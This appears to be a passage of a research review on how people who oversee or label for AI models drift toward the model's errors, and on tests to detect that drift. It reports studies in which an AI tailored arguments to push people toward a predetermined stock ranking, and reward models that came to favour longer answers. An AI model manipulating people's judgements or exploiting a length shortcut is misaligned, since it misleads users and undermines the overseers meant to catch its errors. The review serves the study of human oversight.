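Developers may not notice that their labels have deteriorated. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed some of the preference labels in a public dataset and trained reward models on the result. With 10% of labels reversed, the models' accuracy in ranking pairs of answers fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average score gap between the better and worse answers halved once about 16% of labels were wrong for one model and 33% for a larger one. Reversing labels on the closest 30% of pairs did far more damage than reversing them on the clearest 30%, and annotators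 probably defer most on close calls.

The reward models also relied more on length as the labels got worse. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half the labels were reversed. With half reversed, the labels carry no information about preferences, so a reward model can learn to favour longer answers even when it has nothing useful to learn from.

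Wu reversed labels at random, whereas a model's suggestions shift many labels in the same direction. A reward model can learn this shift as if it were a real preference. If the test labels are shifted the same way, its accuracy on them may even rise. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes both problems in systems that recommend products or media, where users' responses to recommendations amplify bias when they enter the training data and distort evaluation when they enter the test data.

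Asking annotators to confirm their choices is a weak check. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared AI answers and then explained their choices. On some pages, Wu secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They didn't notice the swap in 91% of 200 cases, and many justified the answer they had rejected.

The loop can also improve labels. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), annotators who could see where an image model was unsure of an object's position worked faster and produced better labels. Showing uncertainty directs people's attention without suggesting an answer. Retraining on those labels could make the model more accurate and its uncertainty a better guide for the next round.

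A model can influence labels even when labelers are shown no suggestions. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. Choosing a label takes less writing, so fewer people may be tempted to ask a model, but a developer who receives only the finished labels cannot easily tell who used one.

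## Does adaptation make people better overseers, and how could one tell?

People who work with a model can adopt its mistakes, but they can also learn where it makes them, which lets them override it there and trust it elsewhere. Researchers have tested how well people learn this, mostly with models that advise people rather than score them. Participants in these experiments benefit from finding the model's mistakes, but people whom a model scores often do not.

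### Learning where a model errs

In *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), workers played a game in which they inspected objects on an assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. For each object, the worker could accept Marvin's verdict on whether it was defective, or click a button that gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16, so accepting paid only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. Workers could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong, because the researchers generated the rule for defects at random to keep workers from learning to judge the objects themselves.

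In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker lost money on a small red circle and learned to override Marvin on those, but kept accepting its verdicts on small blue circles. The worker needed about 45 rounds and several more losses to discover that colour made no difference. On average, workers' choices improved as they played.

Workers did worse when Marvin's errors followed two patterns instead of one, and when the objects had more visible features. They also needed the errors to be fairly consistent. When Marvin made mistakes only on objects that fitted a pattern, the share of workers who chose correctly rose over time, even if Marvin got some of those objects right. When Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects in the pattern and 15% of the rest, the share who chose correctly stayed close to 50%. The payoffs may be part of the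 reason, since accepting a verdict on an object outside the pattern then earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4.

Each version had only 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless participants, which probably also removed some who had tried to learn the pattern and failed. What people learn about a model's errors can also go out of date. Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which replacing a model with a more accurate one could make people and AI perform worse together, because the new model made mistakes where people had learned to trust the old one.

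People who know how a model works still need this experience. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* reports that players who won more often with an AI partner had better estimates of its abilities, and argues that people need to analyse an AI's behaviour as well as understand its technology. Researchers have paid less attention to patterns in that behaviour than to overall accuracy. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little earlier research compares how different patterns of AI error affect the people working with it.

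### Teaching people when to use the AI's answer

An owner who already knows a model's weak points can teach them to people, so that people don't have to discover them by losing money. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried to do this with a few well-chosen examples. They assumed that people should use the AI's answer whenever it is more likely to be right than their own. Their program picks the examples one at a time, adding whichever should prevent the most mistakes.

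The researchers asked people questions about Wikipedia passages and gave them a simulated AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the rest. Fifty people worked through nine teaching examples. For each one, they answered the question, saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, studied two related examples, and wrote down a rule about when to trust the AI. They then got 15 new questions, and for each they could either answer themselves or let the AI answer without seeing what it would say. Another 50 people got no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

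The table gives average scores out of 100 for how closely people's final answers matched the correct ones. The last two columns divide the taught group by whether people had written down the right rules.

| | No teaching, AI's answers visible | Taught, AI's answers hidden | Taught, right rules | Taught, wrong rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 57.6 | 58.2 | 62.8 | 53.5 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 57.6 | 67.6 | 73.9 | 60.6 |
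| Questions they left to the AI | 57.8 | 50.7 | 53.4 | 50.0 |

People who were taught did better than the untaught group on the questions they answered themselves and worse on those they left to the AI, so the two groups' overall scores were about the same. But the untaught group could read the AI's answers and use only those that looked right. No group received neither the teaching nor the AI's answers, so the experiment cannot show how much the teaching helped.

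Only 25 of the 50 people who were taught drew the right lessons. Some wrote rules that were too broad, for example that the AI was good at questions about people when it was good only at questions about musicians. Those with the right rules scored 9 points higher overall, but this may be because they were more careful. Their low score on questions left to the AI suggests that even they often ignored their own rules.

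A real model may also be harder to teach people about than a simulated one. Mozannar and colleagues first analysed one of the best models for these questions and found that its errors were concentrated in only a few small areas, which is partly why they used a simulated model instead. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling users directly how well an AI does on particular groups of cases, but the developers would still have to find those groups first.

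### Relying on a model selectively

People may know how accurate a model is without knowing which of its answers are wrong. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, studied this by asking students to judge whether dots on a screen were moving left or right. The students could ask an algorithm for advice, and the researchers told them it was right 70% of the time on easy and hard displays alike. Working alone, students were right about 93% of the time on easy displays and 53% on hard ones, so the best strategy was to take advice only on the hard ones.

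In one experiment, 162 students asked for advice on about 8% of easy displays and 30% to 40% of hard ones, depending on their training. Their accuracy on hard displays reached 61%, but they could have reached 70% by always taking the advice. In the next experiment, the researchers explained this strategy to about half of 65 students. Those students asked for advice on 56% of hard displays, compared with 47% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

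Most students overruled wrong advice on easy displays. On hard ones, each group followed at least 83% of the advice on average, whether it was right or wrong. The students therefore caught the algorithm's mistakes mainly where they did not need its help. The algorithm's errors were random, so the students could hardly have learned to do better on the hard displays.

Choosing between several models may be harder still. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) let people hand decisions to any of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Over ten rounds, people learned little from experience about how far to rely on the systems. Showing them each system's accuracy helped them avoid the bad ones. But even people with full information about quality handed only about 58% of their predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They earned around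 20% less than they would have by always using such a system.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

An explanation of each answer might help people see which answers are wrong, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and made a final choice. About three-quarters of them also saw an explanation of how much each fact about the student had mattered. Across all participants, accuracy rose from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% on the final one. The AI itself was right 73% of the time, so people could have done just as well by copying every suggestion.

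In one case, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside the explanation, and 87% of the people who saw the explanation missed the instruction. This is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems, because the AI agreed with everyone's first choice in that case and the researchers later judged that they had hidden the instruction too well. But people spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 45% of all cases, and they took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with their first one. They are therefore likely to miss a warning sign in an explanation when the AI has made the same mistake they have.

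People seem to do better when they can check an explanation against something they can see. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) showed 713 people blurred photographs, each with a box marking where an AI had supposedly found a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The researchers had placed many of the boxes wrongly, including 40% of those in the first experiment. People's corrections were generally good, and about as good whether most of the errors came early or late. Every participant saw a box, so the study can't show whether a wrong box made people less accurate than no box would have.

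Other explanations make people accept more answers without helping them tell which are right. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites an earlier study in which adding an explanation made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. A list of the facts that influenced a prediction does not show whether the prediction is right, whereas a box on a photograph gives people a claim they can check by looking.

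Understanding an AI better may not help people catch its errors. Pesenti and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Nourani and others in which people who saw the AI do well at first tended to form a more accurate mental model of it. But they also relied on it too much and made more mistakes.

### Predicting a verdict and judging it

A person's mental model can describe what a model will decide or when its decision will be wrong. Bansal and colleagues separate the two. A model's decision boundary divides the cases it accepts from those it rejects, and its error boundary divides the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. If h(x) is the model's verdict on a case x and y(x) is the correct verdict, the model errs when

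h(x) ≠ y(x).

Predicting a verdict requires knowing only h, but recognising an error also requires knowing something about y.

People who see only an evaluator's scores can learn about h and nothing else. Suppose two companies score reports with the same rule, which gives half the weight to length. Longer reports are better at the first company, where readers need every detail, but readers at the second want short ones. A writer who submits the same drafts to both companies gets the same scores, and could not learn from any number of further scores which company's evaluator is making mistakes. The workers who used Marvin did not have this problem, because they could see in the game whether the verdicts they accepted were right.

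The writer can still use their own judgement to find the evaluator's mistakes. For example, they may know that the padding it rewards doesn't help the reader.

An overseer can usually see the evaluator's verdict, so predicting it mainly helps them decide which cases to check. Recognising a wrong verdict takes independent judgement. People don't practise this by trying to score well, because a score brings the same reward whether or not it is deserved. If their standards also drift toward the evaluator's, they become better at predicting its verdicts but worse at noticing its mistakes.

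### When average accuracy hides a loss

People's judgement can improve on some cases while it gets worse on others. Suppose a company's reviewers accept or reject reports, and a model that does the same job is right about 80% of them. Before the reviewers start working with the model, they are right about 70% of reports, regardless of whether the model is right. Some months later, the company tests them without the model. They are now right about 78% of the reports that the model gets right, but only 55% of those it gets wrong. For 1,000 reports, the results are:

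| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers right, out of 800 reports the model gets right | 560 | 624 |
| Reviewers right, out of 200 reports the model gets wrong | 140 | 110 |
| Reviewers right overall | 700 (70%) | 734 (73.4%) |
| Reviewers reach the same verdict as the model | 620 | 714 |

The reviewers' ability to detect the model's errors has fallen by 15 points, but the company would see that accuracy had risen by 3.4 points and might conclude that the model was training them well. If an expert who is always right settles every disagreement between reviewers and model, the only mistakes left are those that both make. These rise by 50%, from 60 to 90. The expert also has fewer disagreements to settle, 286 instead of 380, so the process seems to be running more smoothly.

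The average rises because the model is usually right. Reviewers gain 8 points on reports the model gets right and lose 15 on reports it gets wrong, so their overall accuracy goes up whenever the model is right more than about 65% of the time. If the model were right 95% of the time, their accuracy would rise to almost 77%, although they would be just as bad at catching its mistakes.

Most of the gain may not come from learning either. Suppose the reviewers had learned nothing about reports and had just started giving the model's answer on a random 21% of them. They would be right about 76% of the time when the model is right and 55% when it is wrong. Better judgement would then explain less than 2 points of the 8-point gain.

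### Why ratings and model accuracy are poor checks

Asking reviewers what they think of the model may not be a good substitute for such tests, because their opinions may not show how much it influences them. In Rahman and colleagues' own experiment, 240 people ranked three drug company stocks as investments, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then ranked them again. The AI adapted its arguments to the background and values of half the participants, and 59.2% of this half reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. Yet the two halves did not differ detectably on any of seven ratings of the AI, including its intelligence, correctness and trustworthiness.

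The stocks had no single correct ranking, so these changes do not show that anyone's judgement got worse. People who received the personalised arguments reported feeling more influenced, so asking about influence may reveal something that asking about trust misses. Answers about influence are not dependable either, because people in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with moving dots did not reliably notice a biased algorithm's influence on them.

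People can also rate a model differently when its performance is the same. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) asked 153 people to review a simulated face detector that got 18 of 90 images wrong. Some could correct its mistakes, while others could only mark each result as right or wrong. Those who made corrections trusted the detector less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved during the session. A company that saw trust fall after giving its reviewers a way to make corrections might therefore wrongly conclude that they had become more alert.

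The model's own accuracy is no better as a check, because people can change their behaviour in ways that make its predictions come true. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, told 201 people that an AI had predicted whether they would take both of two boxes or only the second. The first box always held $1. The second held $3 if the AI had predicted they would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In fact, no AI made any predictions. After each of five rounds, participants saw what they had earned and the supposed prediction, which was always "two boxes" for one group and always "one box" for the other.

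Over the five rounds, the measured accuracy of these predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the predictions never changed. The rise came from the group always predicted to take both boxes. People in this group kept finding the second box empty, so more of them took both boxes to get the dollar, and only 30.6% still took one box in the final round. They were adapting sensibly to what they earned, but an observer who looked only at the accuracy figures would have thought the AI was getting better at predicting people.

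The company's reviewers could create the same illusion. If the company treated their verdicts as the correct answers, the model's measured accuracy would rise from 62% to 71.4%, while its true accuracy stayed at 80%. Annotators who have seen a model's suggestions inflate its score in a similar way when their labels are used to grade it.

### Five tests

The company needs to know how its reviewers judge without the model, whether they are right, and whether the model caused any change. No single test can answer all of this, but five tests together can:

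| Test | What the result would mean | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record people's judgements before they first use the model | If later judgements are closer to the model's, people have complied, learned or drifted | Extra work before the model arrives, which nobody can do afterwards |
| Retest them without the model | If the change disappears, they were only complying; if it remains, their own judgement has changed | Time spent working without the model's help |
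| Score them on known model errors | If they catch more of these errors, they have learned; if they catch fewer, their judgement may have drifted | Expert time to establish the right answers |
| Compare them with a second, independent evaluator | If they move toward both evaluators, they have probably improved; if only toward the first, they may have picked up its quirks | Finding an evaluator with different weaknesses |
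| Include raters who have never used the model | If these raters change just as much, the model is not the cause | A second group of people |

Rahman and colleagues recorded people's rankings before they had any contact with the AI. Spillner and colleagues recorded participants' first choice for each student before showing them the AI's suggestion, but participants had already seen its suggestions for earlier students. By the fifteenth student, even a first choice might reflect what they had picked up from the AI. A company therefore needs to record people's judgements before they first use the model.

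Vicente and Matute retested people immediately after removing the AI and found that they still made some of its mistakes. In Liang and colleagues' first two experiments, students alternated between blocks of images with and without advice. A company could do something similar by switching the model off for one day a month, though work would be slower or less accurate that day. Repeated tests would show whether a change lasts and whether it is growing.

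The test on known model errors takes a lot of expert time because experts first have to find the errors. To find 100, they have to check about 500 reports if the model is right 80% of the time, and about 2,000 if it is right 95% of the time. With 100 judgements of such reports before exposure and 100 after, a fall in correct judgements from 70% to 55% would be about 2.2 times its standard error, provided the judgements are independent. A much smaller sample could easily miss a fall of that size.

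Researchers often avoid this expense by creating the errors themselves, as Mozannar and colleagues and Pesenti and colleagues did. Invented errors can be easier to notice than real ones. Beck and colleagues' annotators, for example, caught most mistyped numbers but missed most errors that required an understanding of the rules. A company that planted only typing errors would overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

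Almog and colleagues had graduate students grade every caption as a second evaluator alongside ChatGPT. Another language model would be cheaper than the students but might share the first model's faults, as GPT-4 and Llama may have done in the New York labelling task. If reviewers moved toward both models, they could be learning an error that both make. Experts who have never used the first model are a safer choice, though they cost far more.

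Vicente and Matute's experiments also included people who had not used the AI, and Naito and Shirado, in two of their earlier studies, compared people facing an AI's prediction with others facing a random draw. A comparison group like this shows how much people would have changed anyway. If success on the model's errors fell from 70% to 55% among reviewers with the model and from 70% to 67% among reviewers without it, the model would account for about 12 points of the 15-point drop. The two groups should not discuss cases with each other or read each other's verdicts, because the reviewers without the model could then pick up its tendencies from the others.

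A company can create this comparison with little extra work by introducing the model in two stages and choosing at random who gets it first. After a few months, both groups would judge the same 100 reports without the model, 50 that it gets wrong and 50 that it gets right, in mixed order. At ten minutes a report, an expert would need about 42 hours to check 250 reports and find the 50 errors, and each reviewer would need about 17 hours for the test. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so the company wouldn't need to test reviewers before introducing the model, although a baseline test would make the comparison more precise.

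The same design would work for writers who are scored by a model, as long as they could not tell which reports the model gets wrong. If they could, some might guess the purpose of the test and mark those reports more carefully than usual.
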